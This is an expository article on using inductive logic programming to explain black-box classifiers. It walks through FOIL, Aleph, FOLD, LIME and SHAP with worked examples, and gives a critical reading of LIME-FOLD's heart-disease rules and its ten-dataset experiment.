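# Inductive logic programming for explaining black-box classifiers: LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOIL and related systems

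## Background: logic programs, rule extraction and feature importance

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. It is usually used to learn about the world, for instance which chemical structures make a drug active. Farhad Shakerin and Gopal Gupta of the University of Texas at Dallas developed LIME-FOLD, SHAP-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL from 2018 onwards. These systems instead use ILP to learn a short set of rules that reproduces the decisions of an already trained classifier. The first half of each name refers to LIME or SHAP, methods that score how much each feature mattered for a single decision, and the second half refers to the rule learner, FOLD or FOIL.

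*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of a bank that automates its consumer loans. The bank trains a model on data about past customers (income, age, years in the job, repayment history) and the outcome of each application. The model may classify new applicants very well, but it outputs only "approve" or "decline". That output doesn't explain the decision to the applicant or help an engineer who suspects bias in the old decisions. People call such a model a black box even when they can read all its parameters, because thousands of fitted numbers do not amount to a reason that anyone can check.

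What the bank would like to have beside the model is something of this kind:

```
approve(X) :- steady_job(X), not arrears(X).
```

A logic program, or theory, is a set of clauses. Each clause has a head, before the `:-`, which states the conclusion, and a body, after the `:-`, which lists the conditions that must all hold. Each condition is called a literal. For example, the bank approves X if X has a steady job and nothing shows that X is in arrears. A conclusion follows from the program if any one clause yields it.

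### The ILP task

An ILP system takes background facts $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, and searches for a hypothesis $H$, a set of clauses that together with $B$ proves the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) use an example with four people to show how to turn a table into such a task.

| Name | Enjoys lego | Job | Happy |
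|---|---|---|---|
| alice | yes | lego builder | yes |
| bob | no | lego builder | no |
| claire | yes | estate agent | no |
| dave | no | estate agent | no |

The last column supplies the examples: `happy(alice)` is positive, and `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)` are negative. The other columns turn into facts:

```
lego_builder(alice).    enjoys_lego(alice).
lego_builder(bob).
estate_agent(claire).   enjoys_lego(claire).
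estate_agent(dave).
```

No fact records that bob dislikes lego. ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the program cannot prove counts as false. In symbols, the system looks for an $H$ such that

$$\forall e \in E^+:\ B \cup H \models e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall e \in E^-:\ B \cup H \not\models e$$

where $\models$ means "entails". A hypothesis that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. The clause `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A)` is complete but inconsistent, since it makes bob happy too. Adding a literal gives `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)`, which passes both tests. Real data contain errors, so most systems settle for a hypothesis that covers many positives and few negatives, where a clause covers an example if its body holds for it.

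In *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, Shakerin and Gupta (2018) turn numeric columns into facts by dividing each column into intervals and recording only the index of the interval a value falls in. Their blood-pressure column has cut-points at 97, 120, 153 and 170, and they count the intervals from zero, so a reading of 130 for patient 135 becomes `blood_pressure(135,2)`. Each categorical column becomes a set of yes-or-no predicates, one per value. For example, `chest_pain(X,4)` holds for patients with type 4 chest pain. Later rules can split a numeric column only at its cut-points, so no rule here can separate readings just below 140 from those just above it, even if the black box does.

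Logic programs can also express things that do not fit in a table. For example, the clause `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)`, from *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), links two people through a third. LIME-FOLD and SHAP-FOIL work on tables with one row per patient or applicant, so they mostly do not use this relational power, but they can use negation.

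### Negation as failure

The `not` in the bank's clause is negation as failure: `not p` holds when the program cannot prove `p`. Classical negation would demand more, a proof that `p` is false. Shakerin and Gupta's 2018 paper explains the use of it with birds. The background is

```
bird(X) :- penguin(X).
bird(tweety).   bird(et).
cat(kitty).     penguin(polly).
```

and the examples are that tweety and et fly while kitty and polly do not. Without negation, this task has no solution short of naming the flyers one by one. All that the facts reveal about tweety is that tweety is a bird. Polly, as a penguin, is a bird too, so any general clause that lets tweety fly lets polly fly as well. With negation, two clauses are enough:

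```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The learner invents the predicate `ab0`, short for "abnormal". Proving `ab0(tweety)` requires `penguin(tweety)`, which is neither a fact nor derivable from the facts. The proof fails, so `not ab0(tweety)` holds and tweety flies. The proof of `ab0(polly)` succeeds, which blocks the first clause for polly.

If we add the fact `penguin(et)`, the program can no longer prove `fly(et)`. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new knowledge can remove an old conclusion. The first clause is a default rule, which holds unless a listed exception applies. FOLD, the learner inside LIME-FOLD, produces theories made of default rules and their exceptions. These can be much shorter than theories without exceptions, which would have to list every kind of bird that flies.

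### FOIL and Aleph

FOLD extends an older algorithm, FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990. Cropper and Dumančić describe it as a natural extension of his decision-tree learner ID3 to first-order rules. FOIL builds a theory by sequential covering, one clause at a time. Each clause begins as the most general one possible, `target(X) :- true`, which covers every example. FOIL tries out each available literal as an addition to the body, scores the results and keeps the best. It goes on adding literals until the clause covers no negatives or reaches a length limit. Then the clause joins the theory, FOIL deletes the positives that it covers, and a new clause begins from `true`. The process stops when no positives remain. (The pseudo-code in both of Shakerin and Gupta's papers omits one step: the negatives have to come back for each new clause. Otherwise the second clause would have nothing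 to rule out and would stay as general as it began.)

The score is information gain. For a rule $R$ and a candidate literal $L$,

$$\text{gain}(L,R) = t\,(\log_2 q_1 - \log_2 q_0)$$

where $q_0$ is the share of positives among the examples that $R$ covers, $q_1$ is the same share after the addition of $L$, and $t$ is the number of positives that the rule covers both before and after. On a table, adding a literal can only narrow a rule, so $t$ is simply the number of positives that remain.

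Suppose a rule covers 60 positive and 40 negative examples, and adding a literal narrows it to 45 positives and 5 negatives. The share of positives rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the gain is $45 \times (\log_2 0.9 - \log_2 0.6)$, about 26.3. If a second literal instead narrowed the rule to 10 positives and no negatives, the rule would be perfectly pure, but the gain would be only $10 \times (0 - \log_2 0.6)$, about 7.4. A third literal that kept 58 positives and 30 negatives would have a gain of about 7.9. FOIL chooses the first literal because the factor $t$, the number of positives still covered, makes the gain depend on coverage as well as purity.

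Shakerin and Gupta find two weaknesses in this procedure. The first is that the search is greedy. FOIL adds the literal with the highest gain at each step and never reconsiders, so it can end in a local optimum, a clause that no single addition improves although a quite different clause would be better. Their 2020 paper shows a dataset that three well-chosen clauses can cover. A greedy run needs four, and none of them matches the real groups in the data. As an extreme example, suppose the bank approves people who hold exactly one of two kinds of account, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing about either account alone leaves the approval rate at one half, so every single literal has a gain of zero, and the score cannot guide the search towards the two-literal clauses that would separate the classes perfectly.

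The other weakness is that examples run out. Each added literal shrinks the set on which FOIL scores the next one, and each finished clause removes the positives it covers from the set used for later clauses. On a small set, an irrelevant literal can score very well by chance. Suppose a literal is unrelated to the concept and holds for each example with probability one half. With three positives and two negatives left, it separates them perfectly one time in 32. With a hundred independent literals of this kind to choose from, the chance that at least one does so is about 96 per cent. With the original 60 positives and 40 negatives, this would practically never happen.

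Aleph, Ashwin Srinivasan's ILP system in Prolog, is the baseline in both of Shakerin and Gupta's papers. Like FOIL, it learns one clause at a time, but it starts by picking a positive example and building its bottom clause, the most specific clause that entails the example given the background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with an object that is red and square, plus background clauses stating that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause is then `pos(A) :- red(A), square(A), rectangle(A), polygon(A)`. Literals such as `blue(A)` do not appear in it, so Aleph never considers them. The search starts from the empty body and adds literals only from the bottom clause, trying shorter clauses before longer ones. By default, a clause's score is the number of positives it covers minus the number of negatives, so the three literals in the FOIL example would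 score 40, 10 and 28. Aleph adds the best clause to the theory, removes the positives it covers and picks another example. Because it enumerates clauses up to a set length, it is less vulnerable than FOIL to a bad first step, but it must test many more clauses. It also has many parameters, which Cropper and Dumančić say even experts struggle to set.

### Extracting rules from a trained model

FOIL or Aleph can explain a black-box classifier by learning from the labels it assigns. If the applicants the classifier approves are the positive examples and those it declines are the negative ones, the learned theory describes the classifier. Researchers tried the same with neural networks in the 1990s, and the vocabulary for such methods dates from then. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a classification of these methods in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules*. Tickle,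 Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, call it the ADT taxonomy, after the three surnames. One of its criteria is translucency, which is how much a method draws on the network's internal workings.

Decompositional methods use the model's internal parts, such as weights and units, while pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, still use these categories and call hybrids "eclectic". They describe decompositional methods as highly faithful but computationally demanding, and pedagogical methods as easier to scale and independent of the model's architecture.

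The difference between decompositional and pedagogical methods can be shown with a single network unit that switches on when $4a + 3b - 2c$ exceeds 4, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1. A decompositional method derives a rule from the weights. Together $a$ and $b$ contribute 7, which $c$ can reduce only to 5, and neither $a$ nor $b$ exceeds 4 alone, so the rule is `on :- a, b`. A pedagogical method runs the unit on all eight combinations of inputs and derives the same rule from the two that switch it on. With thirty inputs there would be more than a billion combinations, and the method would have to select which ones to try.

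TREPAN, an early pedagogical method described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), grows a decision tree that approximates a trained network. It queries the network with inputs and uses the outputs as labels. The method doesn't require the model to be a network, and Craven (1996) says in his doctoral thesis that TREPAN works on "any other learned model". Queries also ease the shortage of examples that affects FOIL, because when few training examples reach a branch of the tree, the learner can generate more inputs that belong there. The tree converts directly into rules, since each path from the root to a leaf gives a list of conditions and a conclusion.

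Craven and Shavlik claim two separate virtues for their trees, fidelity to the network and accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules $g$ and the model $f$ give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\right]$$

Accuracy is calculated in the same way as fidelity, but with the true label in place of $f(x_i)$. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 applicants and the rules agree with it on 90. The rules are right on all 100 if the model was wrong in all ten disagreements, but on only 80 if it was right in all ten. In this example, rules with 90 per cent fidelity can therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent, and knowing their accuracy would not be enough to determine their fidelity either.

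Confusing accuracy with fidelity has practical consequences. Alsowail and colleagues extracted 14 rules from a neural network trained on breast-cancer data. The network's accuracy was 0.94 and the rules' was 0.89. Removing three harmful rules raised the rules' accuracy to 0.92, which they describe as closing the gap with the black box, though the gap they measured was in accuracy. They chose which rules to remove by the effect on correct classifications, so the smaller set may agree with the network more or less often than the full set did. Shakerin and Gupta, in their 2020 paper, define fidelity as the extent to which the rules model the black box, and name precision, recall and F1 score as the usual measures. Precision is the share of the rules' positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of actual positives that the rules find, and F1 combines the two. These scores measure accuracy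 when computed against the dataset's labels, so measuring fidelity requires computing them against the black box's answers.

### Feature importance: LIME and SHAP

Rules can match a model's answers on a set of examples without using the same features as the model. For instance, a rule learner with too few examples may pick up a feature that the model ignores. Feature-importance methods help identify the features behind a single decision by giving each feature value a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Such an explanation is local because it covers one decision and its neighbourhood, while a theory for the whole model is a global explanation.

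LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the output of a model $f$ on an example $x$, it generates perturbed copies of $x$, asks the model for its output on each, and gives each copy a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ that falls with its distance $D$ from $x$. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the weighted copies, minimising

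$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

with a limit $K$ on the number of features that may have a non-zero coefficient. Here $z'$ is the copy in a form people can read, such as the presence or absence of a word. The coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME reports sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

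In a small example, a bank's black box approves an applicant (output 1) exactly when she has a steady job and no arrears. The data also record whether she has a landline, which the box ignores. The applicant whose decision we want to explain has a steady job, no arrears and a landline. Instead of sampling, we use all eight combinations of these features and choose $\sigma$ so that each changed feature halves the weight. The best linear fit gives coefficients of 2/3 for the job, 2/3 for the clean record and 0 for the landline, so LIME finds the two features that matter from the box's outputs alone. The sizes of the coefficients depend on the weighting, and if all eight combinations carry equal weight, the two nonzero coefficients drop to 1/2. The linear fit also only approximates the decision, since it predicts 8/9 for this applicant where the box gives 1.

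SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) removes that last defect. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payout is the model's output. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the values of the features in $S$. With $F$ the set of all features, the importance of feature $i$ is

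$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the change in the expected output when the value of $i$ becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. In the tiny bank, suppose that half of all applicants have steady jobs and half, independently, have no arrears. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.25. If the job becomes known first, the expected output rises by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5. If it becomes known after the lack of arrears, the expected output rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The job's score is the average, 0.375. The lack of arrears has the same score, and the landline scores 0. The base value and the scores add up to $0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1$, the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive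 scores that have this property, give missing features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to rely on it more.

Shakerin and Gupta (2020) use SHAP to explain a model's prediction that a patient has heart disease. The patient's thallium test result and maximum heart rate raise the model's output from its base value of 0.44. The absence of type 4 chest pain lowers it, but not enough to change the prediction. Each of these translates into a literal, such as `thal(X,7)` for the test result and `not chest_pain(X,4)` for the absence of type 4 chest pain.

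SHAP keeps the one trained model and averages over the unknown features. The same paper wrongly says that SHAP retrains the model on every subset of the features, which is how an older method, Shapley regression values, works. The distinction matters for explaining a black box because a retrained model is a different model from the one being explained. Even without retraining, the sum takes a lot of computation. A heart dataset with 13 features has 4,096 subsets to go through for each feature, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's weighted regression but replaces LIME's heuristic weights with ones that Lundberg and Lee derive from the Shapley formula. The approximations commonly treat the features as independent, so when income and years in the job are correlated, they evaluate the model partly on combinations that few real applicants have.

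The scores depend on how the method is set up as well as on the black box. The 2019 paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important near one example may be unimportant for the model as a whole, and vice versa. To explain the whole model, they show the user a selection of representative explanations, but the user must work out what these have in common.

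Even exact scores don't show how the features combine logically. If the tiny bank instead approved anyone with a steady job or a clean record, the Shapley values for the same applicant would be 0.125, 0.125 and 0. These are smaller than before, but the same two features still tie and the landline still scores 0. The original bank's rule is one clause with two literals, while the new rule needs two clauses with one literal each. Distinguishing the two rules requires examples of applicants who have only one of the two qualities.

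## LIME-FOLD: default rules from LIME explanations of boosted trees

LIME-FOLD uses LIME to pick out the features that mattered for each row of a table, then uses FOLD to compare many such rows and determine how the features combine. Shakerin and Gupta released the system as a preprint in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. FOLD is slightly older and can learn rules from ordinary data without a black box.

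### FOLD: a default first, then its exceptions

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, designed FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) to improve on the way FOIL handles negation. For every literal `L`, FOIL also tries `not L`. Given the flyers tweety and et and the non-flyers polly and kitty, it learns

```
fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).
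```

This clause sorts the four animals correctly, but it would also classify a dog or a stone as flying, since neither is a cat or a penguin. Information gain can't prevent this, because it scores `bird(X)` no higher than the two negated literals. At the start, half of the examples are positive. Both `bird(X)` and `not cat(X)` keep tweety, et and polly, while `not penguin(X)` keeps tweety, et and kitty. In each case two of the three are positive, so each literal has a gain of $2\,(\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2})$, about 0.83.

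FOLD settles the tie by leaving negated literals out at first. It builds a clause as follows:

1. Starting from `target(X) :- true`, it adds the positive literal with the highest gain, and repeats this until no positive literal has a gain above zero. The result is the default.
2. If the default still covers some negative examples, FOLD swaps the roles. Those negatives become the positive examples, and the positives that the default covers become the negatives.
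3. If any literal has a gain above zero on the swapped sets, FOLD runs the whole procedure on them. It gives the resulting clauses a new head, such as `ab0(X)`, and adds `not ab0(X)` to the default.
4. If no literal has a gain even after the swap, the leftover examples follow no pattern that the available literals could express. FOLD treats this as noise and lists the remaining positives by name.

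Because the search for exceptions is a call to the full procedure, exceptions can have exceptions of their own.

In the bird example, `bird(X)` has a gain of 0.83, while `cat(X)` and `penguin(X)` have none because they cover no flyers. The clause becomes `fly(X) :- bird(X)`, which still covers polly. No further positive literal helps, since `penguin(X)` would keep polly and drop the two flyers, so FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples. Polly is now the only positive, and tweety and et are the negatives, so one third of the examples are positive. Adding `penguin(X)` raises that share to one, for a gain of $\log_2 3$, about 1.58. The recursive call returns a clause whose only condition is `penguin(X)`. FOLD gives it the head `ab0(X)` and adds `not ab0(X)` to the default, which yields the two-clause program shown earlier.

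The trace that Shakerin and colleagues print contains a slip. In it, FOLD deletes tweety and et as soon as `bird(X)` covers them, so the recursive call has polly as its positive example and no negatives. Without negatives, every gain is zero, and FOLD would never learn the exception. *FOLD-R++* (2021), which covers a later version of the algorithm, works through the same example but keeps tweety and et as negatives, which gives the stated result.

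To show how FOLD handles noise, Shakerin and colleagues add a positive example `fly(jet)` without any facts about the jet. FOLD learns the same two clauses plus `fly(X) :- member(X,[jet])`, which holds only for the jet. They also prove that FOLD always terminates with a theory that covers every positive training example and no negative one. However, FOLD can always reach such a theory by listing names, which doesn't help classify new rows. The version of FOLD in LIME-FOLD also limits clause length, so its clauses may cover some negative examples.

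A program learned from UCI's mushroom data has real nesting. (UCI is a public repository of datasets, which all the experiments below use.) In a slightly different order from the original, it reads:

```
poisonous(X) :- ring_type_none(X).
poisonous(X) :- spore_print_color_green(X).
poisonous(X) :- odor_foul(X).
poisonous(X) :- gill_size_narrow(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- gill_spacing_crowded(X), not ab1(X).
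ab2(X) :- odor_none(X), not ab0(X).
ab1(X) :- stalk_shape_enlarging(X).
ab0(X) :- population_clustered(X).
ab0(X) :- stalk_surface_below_ring_scaly(X).
```

The fourth clause classifies a mushroom with narrow gills as poisonous by default. Crowded gills are an exception, unless the stalk widens. So is having no odour, unless the mushrooms grow in clusters or the stalk is scaly below the ring. Shakerin and colleagues note that Aleph and FOIL need nine rules of two literals each, whereas FOLD has three rules with one literal and one rule with two. Their count leaves out FOLD's five exception clauses. With those included, FOLD also has nine clauses, but they contain 12 literals rather than 18. Comparisons of length between default theories and ordinary ones therefore depend on which clauses are counted.

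The same paper extends FOLD to numeric columns. This variant, FOLD-R, sorts the values in a column and picks the threshold with the highest information gain, as the decision-tree learner C4.5 does. On a textbook table of fourteen days, some of them suitable for tennis, it learns

```
play(X) :- overcast(X).
play(X) :- temperature(X,A), A =< 75, not ab0(X).
ab0(X)  :- windy(X), rainy(X).
ab0(X)  :- humidity(X,A), A >= 95, sunny(X).
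```

which classifies all fourteen days correctly. The threshold of 75 comes out of the search itself, so nobody has to cut the temperature column into intervals beforehand.

Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with Aleph on ten UCI datasets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the rules learned from nine parts on the tenth, repeating this for each part. FOLD-R's accuracy averaged 91 per cent and Aleph's 86 per cent. The largest difference was on credit-j, a set of 125 credit applications, where FOLD-R reached 81 per cent and Aleph 53 per cent. Aleph did slightly better on ecoli, a set of 336 proteins, with 91 per cent against FOLD-R's 90 per cent.

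They attribute FOLD-R's advantage to negation as failure. On credit-j, four of its rules have exceptions, and these rules cover positives that would otherwise be missed. On ecoli and a bridges dataset, FOLD-R learned no exceptions and did about as well as Aleph. This is reasonable evidence, but negation isn't the only difference between the two systems. Aleph does not support numeric features, as Shakerin and colleagues point out. On iris, where all the features are flower measurements, FOLD-R scored 95 per cent and Aleph 85.9, and the gap may be due more to FOLD-R's numeric thresholds than to exceptions.

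### Turning a black box into facts

In LIME-FOLD the black box is XGBoost, a program that trains a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can read one such tree but can hardly follow the sum of hundreds. LIME works with any classifier, so the method doesn't require XGBoost. Shakerin and Gupta chose it because it always led to better results, and they say that the approach depends heavily on a classifier that makes few errors. Choosing the classifier this way makes sense if the goal is a good set of rules for the data, but a bank that wants to explain its existing model can't switch to another one to get better rules.

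Before running LIME, the system converts the columns to yes-or-no features and intervals, using a standard method that looks for the cut-points that best separate the classes. This is a step back from FOLD-R. Two years earlier, Shakerin and colleagues had objected that dividing columns this way reduces accuracy and requires expert knowledge of the domain. The cut-points are also based on the labels in the data rather than XGBoost's predictions, so a threshold that matters to the model may fall inside an interval.

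Next, the system classifies each row of the table with XGBoost. The predicted class determines whether the row becomes a positive or a negative example, regardless of its true label. The system then runs LIME on the row and writes facts only for the features that LIME returns, one per feature.

Suppose that XGBoost predicts heart disease for patient 135, whose blood pressure is 130, and that LIME returns three features: the blood pressure, the type 4 chest pain, and the fact that the thallium test did not come out as type 7. The row has 13 features, but the rule learner receives only this:

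```
heart_disease(135).      (a positive example)
blood_pressure(135,2).
chest_pain(135,4).
-thal(135,7).
```

The 2 in the blood-pressure fact is the index of the interval from 120 to 153. The last fact comes from the yes-or-no column "thallium result is 7", where patient 135 has a no. The minus sign is classical negation, so the fact explicitly states that the result is not 7. With a complete table, negation as failure would be enough, because a missing `thal(135,7)` could only mean that the result was not 7. After the filtering, a fact can also be missing because LIME didn't return that feature, and explicit negation distinguishes the two cases.

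These negated facts can also shorten the rules. The thallium test has three results: 3 (normal), 6 (a fixed defect) and 7 (a reversible defect). Without a negated fact, Aleph needs separate clauses for results 6 and 7, but a single clause with `-thal(X,3)` covers both. FOLD treats `-thal` like any other predicate, so it can appear in both defaults and exceptions.

The system writes a fact whether LIME's weight for the feature is positive (for heart disease) or negative (against it), and then discards the weight. FOLD needs the negatively weighted features to learn exceptions. Suppose a sick patient and a healthy one both have high cholesterol, and XGBoost predicted "healthy" for the second because of a normal thallium test. If the system kept only the positively weighted features, both patients would have only the cholesterol fact, and no rule could separate them. With `thal(X,3)` recorded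 for the healthy patient, FOLD can learn that high cholesterol indicates disease unless the thallium test is normal.

The filtering is meant to address a problem FOIL has when only a few rows remain, when an irrelevant literal can separate them by luck. The literal can't do so if LIME has already deleted the facts behind it. The filter also affects the search when many rows remain. The literal in the FOIL example kept 45 of 60 positives and 5 of 40 negatives, for a gain of about 26.3. If LIME returns the feature for only 9 of those 45 and 1 of those 5, the literal is still 90 per cent pure, but its gain drops to about 5.3. FOLD therefore tends to choose features that LIME returns often, even though it doesn't use LIME's weights.

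### The heart-disease program

From all 270 rows of UCI's heart data, LIME-FOLD learned the following program. (The variable here is X, and some conditions stand in a different order from the original, which doesn't affect the meaning.)

```
(1) heart_disease(X) :- chest_pain(X,4), -thal(X,3).
(2) heart_disease(X) :- major_vessels(X,1), slope(X,2).
(3) heart_disease(X) :- sex(X,1), chest_pain(X,4), not ab0(X).
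    ab0(X) :- major_vessels(X,3).
(4) heart_disease(X) :- sex(X,1), blood_pressure(X,5).
(5) heart_disease(X) :- blood_pressure(X,5), slope(X,2).
(6) heart_disease(X) :- slope(X,2), serum_cholestoral(X,3),
                        major_vessels(X,3).
```

Clause 1 predicts heart disease for patients with an abnormal thallium test and type 4 chest pain, which in this dataset means "asymptomatic". Clause 2 applies when a particular slope in the exercise test is flat and one major vessel is coloured under fluoroscopy, a kind of moving X-ray. Clause 3, the only default with an exception, predicts disease for men with asymptomatic chest pain unless three vessels are coloured.

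Clauses 4 and 5 both require blood pressure in interval 5, which Shakerin and Gupta give as 15.7 to 18.6. The unit is presumably centimetres of mercury, so the range would be 157 to 186 in millimetres. Their worked example has only five intervals, numbered from 0 to 4, so this program must use a different division. Pressure in that range indicates disease in a man, and in anyone whose exercise slope is flat. Taken literally, neither clause applies at higher pressures, because each tests for one interval and not for everything above a threshold. Clause 6 combines the flat slope with three coloured vessels and a cholesterol level between 245 and 400 mg/dl.

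The exception, `ab0`, applies only to clause 3. For a man with asymptomatic chest pain, a normal thallium test and three coloured vessels, clause 1 fails because of the thallium test and `ab0` blocks clause 3. Clause 6 still predicts heart disease if his exercise slope is flat and his cholesterol is 300. To find out why the program does *not* predict disease for someone, a reader has to check all six clauses.

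The vessels are also the hardest part of the program to interpret. Shakerin and Gupta write that a higher number means less narrowing, so three coloured vessels should count against heart disease, and they read the exception in clause 3 that way. Yet in clause 6 the same finding counts towards heart disease. The clauses don't contradict each other logically, since the effect of a finding can depend on the other conditions present. But a cardiologist would probably ask whether XGBoost itself treats the finding this way or whether the pattern is an accident of fitting a few rows, and there is no way to tell from the program.

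To support the program, Shakerin and Gupta compare the features it uses with XGBoost's feature ranking, which is based on how much each feature improves the splits in the trees. They report that LIME-FOLD tends to use the highly ranked features, while Aleph's 18 clauses for the same data include some features that XGBoost rarely uses. This comparison, made by eye on a single dataset, is the closest they come to checking that the rules reflect how the model reaches its predictions, as well as the predictions themselves.

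### The experiment on ten datasets

Shakerin and Gupta compared three set-ups on ten UCI datasets, using five-fold cross-validation: Aleph on the unfiltered data, LIME-FOLD on the data filtered by LIME, and Aleph on the same filtered data. (They call the last set-up LIME-ALEPH, but a quite different system also has that name.) The table gives the F1 scores and the running times in seconds.

| Dataset | Rows | Aleph, F1 | Aleph on filtered data, F1 | LIME-FOLD, F1 | Aleph, time | LIME-FOLD, time |
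|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-j | 125 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1680 | 15 |
| breast-w | 699 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 83 | 7.8 |
| ecoli | 336 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 132 | 3 |
| kidney | 400 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 24 | 0.6 |
| voting | 435 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 252 | 1.8 |
| autism | 704 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 480 | 10.8 |
| ionosphere | 351 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1080 | 4.8 |
| sonar | 208 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 834 | 9.6 |
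| heart | 270 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 277 | 18.6 |
| wine | 178 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 18 | 1.8 |

The LIME-FOLD paper reports average F1 scores of 0.82 for Aleph, 0.82 for Aleph on the filtered data and 0.89 for LIME-FOLD. The columns of scores in its table average 0.80, 0.81 and 0.89, so LIME-FOLD's lead is slightly larger than reported. LIME-FOLD has the highest score on every dataset except kidney. The paper doesn't state whether the rules were scored against the true labels or against XGBoost's predictions. Each dataset was also filtered before it was split, so LIME had processed the test rows too.

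LIME-FOLD's lead over plain Aleph varies widely by dataset. It is largest on autism, where LIME-FOLD scores 0.33 higher, about two fifths of the total improvement. Aleph's problem there is low recall, as its rules find only 43 per cent of the positives, while LIME-FOLD's find 88 per cent. Credit-j, ecoli and sonar supply most of the remaining improvement, with gains between 0.11 and 0.16. On the other six datasets the difference is between 0 and 0.03.

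Aleph's average F1 score barely changes when it gets the filtered data, but its scores on some datasets change a lot. F1 rises by 0.12 on sonar and 0.09 on ecoli, and falls by 0.13 on breast-w. Filtering generally makes Aleph's rules more precise, with average precision rising from 0.85 to 0.91 and average recall falling from 0.77 to 0.76. On breast-w, recall drops from 0.87 to 0.65. One plausible explanation is that deleting facts makes it harder for a clause to cover a row, so the clauses miss more rows but are more reliable on the ones they cover.

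The experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from LIME or FOLD. LIME's filter alone barely improved Aleph's results on average. Measuring FOLD's effect alone would require running it on the unfiltered data, and Shakerin and Gupta report no such run, although they claim that LIME-FOLD outperforms FOLD. Shakerin (2019) makes the same claim in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, a summary of his doctoral research, again without figures for FOLD. If FOLD alone also scored 0.89, LIME would have added nothing to the score, but if it scored 0.80, the whole gain would depend on using the two together.

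The closest available evidence is the FOLD-R experiment of 2017, in which the learner ran without LIME and its average accuracy was five points above Aleph's. In the LIME-FOLD experiment, the lead in average accuracy over plain Aleph is also about five points, going by the columns. This suggests that FOLD may account for much of the gain, but it is only weak evidence, because FOLD-R chooses its own numeric thresholds and eight of the ten datasets are different. Even the results on the two shared datasets, credit-j and ecoli, can't be compared directly, because Aleph's own accuracy differs between the papers. On credit-j it was 53 per cent in 2017 and 78 per cent in the later paper, while on ecoli it fell from 91 to 84. Data preparation and settings must matter a great deal if the baseline can change by as much as 25 points.

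A FOLD-only run would also not separate the effects of other changes. The filtered data have fewer facts per row than the ordinary data, include explicitly negated facts such as `-thal(135,7)`, and use XGBoost's answers as labels. A short script could add the negated facts to the full table without LIME. Shakerin and Gupta credit these facts with part of the reduction in clauses when Aleph runs on the filtered data, so some of that reduction may come from a better encoding and not from knowing which features mattered.

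### Shorter and faster?

LIME-FOLD learned fewer clauses than either Aleph set-up on all of the ten datasets except breast-w and wine. On kidney, Aleph with filtered data has the best F1 score but needs almost twice as many clauses as LIME-FOLD. UCI's Adult dataset, which is larger and not among the ten, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Shakerin reports that LIME-FOLD learned 6 rules from it, compared with nearly 130 for Aleph, and scored higher on precision, recall, accuracy and F1.

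The numbering of the heart program suggests a count of six clauses, or seven with the exception. The difference hardly matters against Aleph's 18, but it could for a program like the mushroom one, where more than half of the clauses are exceptions. FOLD also prunes its theory after the search. It removes literals that rule out few negatives and then, starting with the clauses that cover the fewest positives, drops every clause whose removal leaves the coverage unchanged. This pruning shortens the theory regardless of what LIME contributed, so the clause counts, like the F1 scores, don't isolate LIME's effect.

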